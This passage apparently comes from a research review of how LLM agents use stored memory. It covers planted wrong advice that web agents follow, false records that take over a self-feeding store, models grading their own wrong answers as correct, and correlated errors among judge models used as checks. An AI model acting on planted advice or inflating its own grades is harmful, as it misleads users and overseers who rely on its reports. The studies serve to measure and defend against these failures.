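Altering lessons usually made little difference to success, whereas altering trajectories usually lowered it. This held across Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, even though each model wrote its own lessons and the larger ones would be expected to write better ones.

ReasoningBank is the clearest case because its agents read only lessons, not trajectories. Removing the lessons lowered success in all four groups of WebArena tasks. Garbling them or replacing them with symbols left success almost unchanged and sometimes raised it slightly. If symbols work nearly as well as lessons, the content of the lessons cannot explain much of the gain. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the presence of a block of text, or its style, may be responsible.

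However, success rates can hide changes in behaviour. If a lesson helps on five tasks and hurts on five others, removing it leaves the average unchanged. Zhao and colleagues also examined WebArena tasks that an agent solved without lessons and failed with them. On shopping tasks, they attributed 45% of these failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash to the agent pursuing a goal suggested by the lesson instead of the user's, 32% to outdated assumptions about the page, and 23% to jumping to a conclusion. For Qwen3-32B, distraction from the user's goal accounted for 79%. Some of these failures may be chance, but the cases of distraction show that lessons affect what the agent does.

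Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why lessons have so little effect overall. Many are too general, or fit the current task too poorly, to guide a particular action. Models also seem to give them little weight. When the team estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output, lessons contributed little throughout, and the record of the current attempt dominated in the later layers of the network. Finally, a model may already know enough that memory has little to add. The example is question answering, where Qwen3-32B used ExpeL on 100 questions from each of two sets:

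| What the agent read | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered memory | 62% | 48% |
| Blank trajectories | 65% | 43% |
| Shuffled trajectories | 63% | 46% |
| Unrelated trajectories | 63% | 47% |
| Blank lessons | 63% | 47% |
| Garbled lessons | 64% | 44% |
| Unrelated lessons | 65% | 45% |
| Symbols instead of lessons | 64% | 45% |

With 100 questions, chance could produce differences this small. The agent still got more than half of the MuSiQue questions wrong, so its prior was hardly enough there. A better explanation may be that attempts at other questions rarely contain the missing facts. Each row also alters only one kind of memory, either lessons or trajectories, so the unaltered kind may have made up for the altered one.

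### When an agent copies its own false answers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, found much stronger effects from stored text. They had a model repeatedly answer a question from a store of records. The store starts with ten records of a figure for an invented company, and nine of them have one wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, the software picks eight records at random, the model answers from them, and the software adds the answer to the store as a new record. The software never deletes any records.

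The outcome depends on the copy probability $\gamma(\varphi)$, which is the chance that the model gives a false answer when a fraction $\varphi$ of the retrieved records are false. If a store of $n$ records has a false share $f$, the expected change in that share at each step is about

$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f) - f}{n}$

where $\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)$ is the average of $\gamma$ over the possible draws. The false share tends to rise when the model adds false answers at a higher rate than the store already contains them.

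The runs nearly always ended near one of two extremes. Of 220 runs with five models of 8 to 27 billion parameters, 173 ended with mostly false records, 39 with mostly true ones, and eight in between. Chen and colleagues call the mostly false outcome "capture".

Two runs with Gemma 3 27B ended very differently, although the first draw in each contained seven false records out of eight. In one run, the model gave the true figure despite that draw, as it did in 148 of its 150 answers, and the store ended 7% false. In the other, it copied the false figure and never gave the true one, and the store ended 99% false. When a simulated reader gave false answers at a fixed rate, whatever it retrieved, the store often ended between these extremes. The split therefore comes from models copying more as false records accumulate.

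Capture was also common in larger models. Chen and colleagues had predicted it in fewer than half of the runs with frontier models. In their abstract they report 85%, including all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. In their summary figure they instead give 79%, the same rate as for the smaller models.

A model's only information about an invented company comes from the records, so copying the majority is reasonable. Real facts are a better test of the prior. Chen and colleagues took 36 capitals from Wikidata and asked each model for each one ten times with an empty store to measure how reliably it recalled them. They then planted a different real capital as the false answer. When all eight retrieved records gave the wrong capital, the models copied it 71.1% of the time for the third of facts they recalled least reliably, and still copied it 41.1% of the time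 for the third they recalled most reliably.

A nearly clean store can also deteriorate. When the false share $f$ is small, a draw of eight contains a false record with a probability of about $8f$. The model then adds false answers at a rate of about $8f \times \gamma(1/8)$, which is greater than $f$ whenever

$\gamma(1/8) > \frac{1}{8}$

False records can spread if a model that reads eight records, one of them false, copies the false one more than one time in eight. Comparing the measured copy probability with this threshold correctly predicted whether the share of false records rose or fell in 353 of 360 runs on real facts. The threshold does not depend on what the model knows, so knowledge helps only by making the model less likely to copy the false record.

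### Changing the loop

Chen and colleagues tried four changes to the loop, with five models and three starts for each:

| Change | Store starts mostly true | Store starts mostly false |
|---|---|---|
| Supply 15 verified true answers during the run | Not part of the comparison | Capture in 20% of runs if they came first, 33% if spread out, 40% if last and 47% with none |
| Save an answer only if it agrees with the majority | Helped or made no difference | False share reached 99% for every model |
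| Show the model its own previous answer in a fixed slot | Helped, though not consistently across starts | No clear effect |
| Label where each record came from | No harm | Did not reduce capture |

The 47% baseline was lucky, since the same set-up gave 79% with 44 starts per model. Early correction still beat late correction in a repeat with 220 runs per schedule. Adding a true record to a store of $n$ records multiplies the false share by $n/(n+1)$, a relative drop of 9% in a store of ten and less than 1% in a store of 150. Labels giving each record's origin made no difference because the origin did not indicate whether the record was true.

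All of these figures come from random retrieval, whereas most agents look for the stored text most similar to the new task. Chen and colleagues tried that too, in a small test:

| False records at the start | Capture with random retrieval | Capture with retrieval by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 3% |
| 90% | 93% | 100% |

A similarity search cannot distinguish true records from false ones because the question does not contain the answer. The search kept returning the same eight records, so each run stayed with whichever answer was more common at the start. In an agent that searches by similarity, one false note among ten would therefore be much less likely to take over than the main experiment suggests, but a store that is already mostly false would be no safer.

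### Following bad advice on a live website

An agent on a website should have a better chance of noticing a bad note, because the site responds to every action. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, gave web agents plausible but wrong advice that referred to real features of the site, and kept it in view at every step. They used 77 WebArena tasks on which earlier runs had been sensitive to memory. A judge model decided whether the agent's first action followed the advice, which it did on 63% to 72% of tasks for each of five models. These are the success rates on the tasks where the agent complied:

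| Model | Without memory | With wrong advice | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 23.4% | 21.3% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 26.4% | 17.0% | 36% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 38.1% | 30.9% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.3% | 27.8% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 49.0% | 23.5% | 52% |

Only the last two drops are statistically clear. The stronger models followed wrong advice about as often as the weaker ones, but they had more successes to lose. Once wrong advice had changed their course, the two Qwen models returned to their original path in only 7% to 15% of cases.

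These tasks probably overstate the effect, because the researchers chose them for their sensitivity to memory. So they also built 231 longer tasks, called MemTrapBench, without selecting them by outcome. Wrong advice lowered success on these by 10 to 26 points, and good advice raised it by 26 to 31. Advice written for another task on the same site changed success by less than three points. Moving the wrong advice from the system prompt to the bottom of each page made almost no difference, so the agents were not following it only because it was in the system prompt.

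Agents that retrieve whole past attempts show a similar tendency. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, which they call experience-following. Similar tasks often have similar right answers, so the correlation alone does not prove copying. But when the researchers replaced a driving agent's stored outputs with correct ones and retrieved the same examples, its performance immediately improved, so errors in memory had been causing errors in new attempts.

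Xiong and colleagues then compared four rules for what to store, mostly using GPT-4o-mini:

| What the agent stored | Questions about patient records | Driving | Identifying network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

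Storing every attempt was worse than adding nothing for two of the agents and made no real difference for the third. In the 2026 version of their paper, Xiong and colleagues add that some attempts that look correct can still mislead an agent that reads them later.

### Why an agent ignores one note and follows another

Zhao and colleagues found that agents on WebArena barely reacted to altered lessons, while Chen, Bai and Yuille found that agents on the same benchmark followed bad ones. The two studies altered the lessons in different ways. The bad advice in *The Compliance Trap* gave agents wrong actions they could take on the current page, which symbols, garbled text and unrelated advice seldom do. Unrelated advice had little effect in either study.

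A likely explanation is that agents act on notes that fit the task and name a concrete action, and ignore general ones. Stored trajectories are full of concrete actions, which would explain why altering them did more damage. In one group of MemTrapBench tasks, the good advice included a value that the agent needed but could not find on the page, and success rose by 58 to 74 points. The false lessons that Zhu and colleagues tested on retail tasks were also about specific known errors, and agents repeated those errors more often when they could see the lessons.

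If this is right, an instruction to keep every lesson general, like the one in ExpeL, makes false lessons less harmful and true ones less useful. No one has yet varied truth and specificity separately. A researcher could do so by writing each lesson in four versions of equal length (true or false, specific or general) and recording how the agent's actions change as well as whether it succeeds.

Memory therefore does more than echo the weights. In the test with capitals, the weights favoured the right answer, but the model often followed the stored note instead. A model's prior may determine what it writes, but in a later session the model treats the note as evidence, whether it came from the prior, a user or an accident. Gemma's two runs had identical weights and started from almost the same evidence, yet they ended with opposite memories.

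### Does a strong prior block true notes too?

One reason a known fact gives only partial protection may be that copies of a record look like independent evidence. Suppose a model is 99% sure of a capital and reads eight records that name another city. If it treats each record as an independent source that is right 70% of the time, its confidence in the first city should fall to about 10%. If all eight are copies of a single record, it should fall only to about 98%. An agent that saves its own answers produces many such copies. Chen and colleagues did not test whether models reason this way, but the example shows that stored notes can reasonably outweigh even a very strong prior when the store doesn't show where they came from.

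The same protection may also lead a model to reject correct notes. A model can compare a note with what it already believes, but not directly with the truth. If it is confidently wrong about how a program works, a user's correct note contradicts its belief just as a false note about a well-known capital would. For the best-known capitals, the correct answer survived 59% of the time when every note in the store gave the same false answer. If this resistance comes from confidence, an equally confident mistake would survive just as often when every note gave the correct answer.

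That is a prediction, because the experiment only tested false notes that contradicted facts the models had learned. Chen and colleagues tried to find out whether confidence, rather than correct knowledge, competed with the stored notes, but their measure of confidence was too unstable to tell. Facts that ranked high on it in one half of the data scored slightly lower than the rest in the other half.

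A warning to be sceptical offers more direct evidence. Chen, Bai and Yuille told Qwen3.5 27B to verify its memory before acting on it. From their figures, the effects on MemTrapBench were:

| Advice in memory | Change in success without the warning | Change in success with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −21.2 points | −4.0 points |
| Good | +30.7 points | +19.7 points |

Scepticism blocked some good advice, but it removed about 81% of the harm and only 36% of the benefit. The agent could presumably check the advice against the page, which a comparison with its prior alone would not allow. Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on the share $p$ of stored advice that is wrong. It helps on balance if

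$17.2\,p > 11.0\,(1-p)$

which means that $p$ has to be above 39%. An agent with a cleaner memory would do better without the warning, at least on tasks like these.

An agent can also try the task without memory first and consult memory only after it fails. On the 77 WebArena tasks, Qwen3.5 27B succeeded 50.6% of the time this way, compared with 41.6% when good advice was always in view. It relied on its prior for the tasks it could already do and used the notes only where it had failed. But the researchers tested this only with good advice, and the agent needs a reliable way to know that it has failed.

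None of these experiments used notes about values. An agent told to verify such a note might have little to compare it with except its own trained preferences. It would then reject any note that conflicted with them, whether the note was good or bad. Notes about values also tend to be general, and agents seem to ignore general notes. Both points suggest that the weights would override notes about values more often than notes about facts. The one relevant result, a small one, points the other way. Tallam's agent stayed more decisive after it got its careful description back, apparently because of what it remembered.

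## Which checks can correct the model that wrote the lesson

An agent told to doubt its memory will ignore some good advice as well as bad. A more precise remedy would target only the notes that the writer overrated. But the checker, whether a test, a second model or a person, may make the same mistakes as the writer. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) derive how much a check can correct when its errors overlap with the writer's, and try several checks on stored answers and database queries.

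### How overrated memories gain influence

Each stored attempt has a true usefulness $U$, which is 1 if the attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong. It also has a self-grade $r$, which the agent assigns without seeing the correct answer. The bias of the self-grade is

$b = r - U$

A wrong attempt that the agent grades at 0.8 therefore has a bias of 0.8. A checker scores the same attempt $V$, with error $\nu = V - U$.

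The Echo Gap is a pattern with two parts. The agent overrates its wrong attempts on average, and the wrong attempts it overrates most have the most influence on later tasks. If $n$ is how often the agent reuses an attempt, the two conditions are

$E[b \mid U=0] > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Cov}(b, n \mid U=0) > 0$

Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers to factual questions as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. The second condition is nearly guaranteed if the software prefers memories with high scores, because it then retrieves a wrong memory more often when that memory has a higher score.

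Asadolahi and colleagues prove how large the effect can be by comparing two stores, each with $W$ wrong memories and $R$ right ones. Right memories score 1 in both. Wrong memories score 0 in the honest store and $b$ in the inflated one. A memory's influence is its chance of retrieval multiplied by the trust $\tau(Q)$ that the agent places in a memory with stored score $Q$. Inflation multiplies the total influence of the wrong memories by

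$A = A_{\text{ret}} \times A_{\text{tr}}$

The first factor comes from retrieval. If the software picks memories with probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where a lower temperature $T$ means a stronger preference for high scores, then

$A_{\text{ret}} = \frac{e^{b/T}\,(W + R\,e^{1/T})}{W e^{b/T} + R\,e^{1/T}} \le e^{b/T}$

Suppose a store has 20 wrong and 80 right memories, an inflation of 0.8 and a temperature of 0.5. Without inflation, each wrong memory has a weight of 1 and each right one a weight of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, so the wrong ones get 3.3% of retrievals. Inflation raises the weight of each wrong memory to $e^{1.6}$, or about 5, which raises their share of retrievals to 14.4%, about 4.4 times what it was.

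The second factor is trust, which matters even if retrieval ignores scores, provided the agent can see them:

$A_{\text{tr}} = \frac{\tau(b)}{\tau(0)}$

If the agent gives a memory scored 0.8 twice the weight of one scored 0, the influence of the wrong memories in the example doubles again, to about 8.8 times its honest level. The theorem compares two fixed stores, so it does not show that errors keep growing over time.

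### How independent a check has to be

Rescaling the self-grades cannot fix this, because two memories with the same grade would get the same new grade even if only one of them was right. A correction needs separate evidence about each memory. Suppose the software moves every stored score part of the way towards the checker's score. The checker's error has a part that follows the writer's bias and a part that does not:

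$\nu = \beta b + \eta$

Here $\beta$ measures how closely the checker repeats the writer's bias, and $\eta$ is unrelated noise. From the formula that Asadolahi and colleagues derive, the best possible adjustment removes this share of the variance in the bias:

$\frac{(1-\beta)^2}{(1-\beta)^2 + v}, \qquad v = \frac{\text{Var}(\eta)}{\text{Var}(b)}$

With $v$ at 0.5, the results are:

| How far the checker repeats the writer's bias ($\beta$) | Share of the variance removed |
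|---|---|
| −0.5 (harsh where the writer is lenient) | 82% |
| 0 (unrelated) | 67% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 7% |
| 1 | 0% |

The Error-Independence Assumption requires that the checker's score track the truth and that its errors be independent of the writer's. Asadolahi and colleagues call this a necessary condition for correction, but their formula supports a weaker claim. Overlap between the two sets of errors, $\beta$, reduces the benefit of a check and makes it useless only when $\beta$ reaches 1.

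Some checks only flag suspicious memories, so their usefulness also depends on their precision, the share of flagged memories that are wrong. If demoting a wrong memory gains $g$ and demoting a right one loses $h$, demoting flagged memories helps when precision is above $h/(g+h)$. That threshold is 50% if the gain and loss are equal, and 75% if the loss is three times as large as the gain.

### Stronger judges without new evidence

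Asadolahi and colleagues compared checks using 300 answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had both written and graded. Before any correction, the stored grades correlated with the truth at only 0.22.

| Check | Correlation of its errors with the writer's bias | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Correlation of stored grades with the truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling Haiku again | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
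| Haiku as an adversarial judge | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Retrieved documents | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The GPT judges come from a different company than the writer, so self-preference cannot explain their failures. Combining judges did not help much either. The errors of the two strongest judges correlated at 0.69, and when all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

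These results don't separate the two parts of the assumption, because only one check did well on both. GPT-5.4 improved the store more than resampling Haiku did, even though GPT-5.4's errors tended to match the writer's and the resampled grades' errors didn't. Across the checks in the table, improvement depends mostly on how closely a check's results match the truth.

The store was also unusual in that only 15 of the 144 answers Haiku had marked as correct were correct. A judge that never learned an obscure fact cannot confirm it, however independent its errors are, but a retrieved document may contain the answer. The stronger judges' failure here is therefore good evidence about checking facts missing from a model's weights, but weaker evidence about checking faulty reasoning that a better model could follow and reject.

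### Checking database queries by running them

The correction method, called LUCID, lowers a memory's grade from 1 to 0 when a program finds signs that the attempt failed. Asadolahi and colleagues tested it on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent must translate into database queries. The program checks the queries without using the correct answers. It flags a query that crashes, times out, gives different results on repeated runs, or returns nothing when the question expects an answer. It also flags a query that searches for a name missing from the question, which suggests the agent copied the name from another memory.

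Each agent answered the questions in two different orders:

| Agent | First order | Second order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Memory corrected by LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

Self-graded memory still beat no memory by 1.6 points, even though the grader passed 76% of the wrong queries. The inflated grades seem to have reduced the benefit of memory without making it harmful overall. The program missed many wrong queries, but 90% of the queries it flagged were wrong, compared with about 46% of all queries in memory. No agent was tested with an equal number of memories demoted at random, so some of the gain could come from making the agent more cautious in general.

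Asadolahi and colleagues also argue that errors in memory led to more errors. Of the queries the agent had marked as correct, 42% were wrong. Their model predicts 45% with feedback and 28% without it. But the 28% prediction assumes that the agent would fail only 32% of questions with a clean memory. That was its failure rate when the retrieved memories happened to be right, and those questions were probably easier. They found the same pattern within three difficulty bands, but bands that broad can still mix easy and hard questions.

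The agent with no memory failed 47.6% of the questions. Since the grader passed 76% of wrong queries and 90% of right ones, a model without feedback then predicts

$\frac{0.476 \times 0.76}{0.476 \times 0.76 + 0.524 \times 0.90} \approx 43\%$

This is closer to the observed 42% than the prediction with feedback is. The experiment is good evidence that demoting failed queries helps, but little evidence that the errors had compounded.

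Running programs can also help compare work by different models. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested this on the Python problems in HumanEval+, counting two programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs for the same inputs. Programs passed the hidden tests 95.2% of the time when all the models' programs agreed and 52.9% of the time otherwise.

Execution gives evidence independent of the model only about what happens when the code runs. If the agent misreads a question and writes a query that runs perfectly, LUCID's program does not flag the mistake. Tests the agent writes itself can contain the same misreading.

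### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

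Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. On RewardBench, a test for judge models, each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. A standard formula converts the average correlation $\bar\rho$ among $n$ judges into a number of independent votes:

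$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$

The three judges therefore carried about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. If the correlation stayed the same, adding more judges could never provide more information than 1.8 independent judges would.

The errors of smaller open models correlated with those of the large commercial models at only 0.07. A panel of six large models and five small ones gave 3.8 effective votes, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the small models were wrong more often. Choosing a checker only for its independence can therefore make the result worse.

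*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families provided 2.2 to 2.5 effective votes when deciding how two sentences were related. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a collection of medical cases that leading models find hard, most of the seven systems picked the same wrong option in nine of 11 multiple-choice cases.

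But asking a different model is still better than asking the same one again. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, a vote of four models solved 70.0%, compared with 43.3% for a vote of 32 answers from one model. Some of the difference came from stronger models on the panel, but panels of different models still gained 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points when Liu matched the models for accuracy.

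How much a vote among models helps depends on the subject. All four models gave the same wrong answer on none of the AIME problems, 3% of a set of graduate science questions, and 14.3% of questions on a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question. A vote cannot detect these errors because the models all agree.

Liu's models solved each problem without seeing one another's answers. Similarly, a second model could diagnose the raw record of an agent's attempt before reading the first model's lesson. Reviewers of finished lessons can sometimes make independent errors too. The two reviewers in Execute-Distill-Verify jointly approved 12% of the wrong lessons, close to the 13% expected from their separate approval rates if their errors were unrelated.

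It may be possible to choose independent checkers without an answer key. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the open-ended writing of 38 models using a file compressor, which shrinks two texts more when they share patterns. On other tasks, wrong answers overlapped more among the models with the most similar writing (an average of 0.167) than among those with the least similar (0.086), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap. The link remained after they accounted for the models' accuracy and the meaning of their texts. They have not yet tested whether choosing checkers with dissimilar writing produces better corrections.

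### Asking the same model several times

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested a check that uses only one model. Before the agent saves a fact, the model rates five times, from 0 to 1, how well the source text supports it. The software saves the fact only if the average rating is at least 0.7.

They planted errors by changing one detail in true facts from recorded conversations, such as the country someone had moved from. Half of the facts offered to the gate were therefore false. With Qwen2.5-32B, the false share of the facts it saved fell to 34.1% on one set and 36.7% on another. It fell to 1.2% on short artificial texts. From the reported rates, the results on the two sets of conversations were:

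| Conversations | False facts rejected | True facts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo (long, with many facts only implied) | 35 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| MSC (shorter, with facts stated directly) | 19 of 41 | 3 of 41 |

The agent's memory already contained the true version of each fact, so the model could detect a contradiction that it might have missed in ordinary use. On the artificial texts, at a looser threshold, increasing the number of ratings from one to ten lowered the false share only from 6.9% to 5.6%, so most of the benefit must have come from comparing each fact with its source.

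Zhang and Li acknowledge that when the source does not settle a claim, the model may consistently approve a plausible error. A lesson also depends most on the writer's prior in these cases. Averaging repeated ratings reduces random variation, but it does not remove a bias in the weights, which affects every rating. Requiring agreement with existing memories can be even worse. In the store of company figures, this requirement helped a false majority take over.

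### New evidence, and who gets to read it

*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that when a model gave the same answer to a medical question in all eight attempts, that answer was wrong 13% to 22% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Telling the model to play devil's advocate overturned none of the 746 unanimous answers. Adding retrieved documents with arguments against the answer overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

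The documents clearly gave the model some information, but right answers were much more common than wrong ones. With figures from the middle of those ranges, the documents would lead the model to overturn about 36 wrong answers and 36 right ones in every 1,000. These reversals are useful for deciding which answers a person should review, but if demoting a right answer does as much harm as demoting a wrong one does good, automatic demotion would have no net benefit.

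Several reviewers reading the same bad document may not be much better than one. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated decisions that needed approval from two of three reviewers. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, they approved an unsafe action in 97.3% of cases. Changing the reviewing models lowered the rate only to 96.8%, while using separate sources of evidence lowered it to 6.7%. The researchers programmed the simulated reviewers to depend on their evidence, so the results illustrate the problem but don't measure how real models behave. An agent's log could cause the same problem if it contains the agent's false claim that it finished the task. A program that extracts failed actions directly from the environment's replies doesn't rely on that claim.

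Human reviewers are more independent of one another than models are. By Kohli's measure, people judging the same sentences provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

How well a person can correct an agent depends on how far their errors overlap with the model's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), on medical diagnosis, notes that doctors make mistakes when tired and give too much weight to conditions they have seen recently, while models change their answers when the same information appears in a different order. But models also learn from text that doctors wrote, and may pick up the same misleading rules of thumb. A hospital would have to compare doctors and models on the same cases to find out whether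 they share these errors. A person who reviews an agent's lessons also needs to see the original record, since a well-written lesson may leave out the evidence against it.

### What independence could mean for values

No test can determine $U$ when the question is whether the agent should have told the upset customer about the delivery delay, so nobody can calculate the writer's bias or the checker's error. Researchers can still measure how much models agree about values, and have found strong agreement.

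*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin et al., 2026) tested ten American and Chinese models on dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, in which each possible action expressed a value, such as security or benevolence. Each model's profile recorded how often it chose each of ten values. The correlation between profiles was 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models, while for pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

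The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. Each person answered about 110 questions, while most of the models answered 15,000, so the human profiles contain more random variation. Two models could also have the same overall profile and still choose differently in a particular dilemma. The average human profile had a 0.99 correlation with the average model profile, so the models may share something close to an average human opinion. A panel of models could therefore miss a view that a minority of people hold strongly.

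Models also give similar reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models which moral principles made an action wrong in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. The share of chosen principles that two judges had in common averaged 0.69 between leading models, 0.42 between people and 0.35 between a person and a model. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), the ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6% of all their mentions, while the ten that people mentioned most made up 35.2% of theirs. The models matched people's judgements best where people agreed with one another.

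Shared training data and similar training methods could explain this agreement, though none of these studies tests the cause. Agreement between models is weak evidence where they also share errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 correlated at 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safe answers. They counted any departure from the dataset's preferred answer as an error, though the preferred answer is not necessarily morally right.

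Choosing a standard is one way to make the assumption usable. If the agent should follow the company's policy, $U$ can measure whether a lesson matches it. A manager who says "always tell customers about delays" then supplies evidence from outside the weights. The manager could still be morally wrong, but the agent would have a definite instruction to compare its lesson with.

If nobody has the authority to choose a standard, independence could mean that reviewers formed their opinions in different ways. A researcher could ask each reviewer to judge the raw log before seeing the agent's lesson, then measure how often the reviewers agree. But disagreeing with the writer doesn't make a reviewer a good checker, since a reviewer who answered at random would also be independent. Without a standard, the researcher can't measure whether a reviewer's judgments are correct.

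Human reviewers have priors too. Two managers may both care most about avoiding complaints, and because developers train models on human preferences, people with similar opinions may have helped shape the model that wrote the lesson. A customer who had waited for a late parcel would bring a different view. If a manager and that customer both thought the agent should have mentioned the delay, that would be better evidence than agreement between two managers. If they disagreed, the agent could store both opinions and who held them, instead of turning one into a general rule.

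Part of the lesson may also be a factual claim. If the agent writes that upset customers cancel their orders when they hear about a delay, the company can check how often this happens. The reviewers would then only have to decide whether preventing those cancellations justifies keeping customers uninformed.
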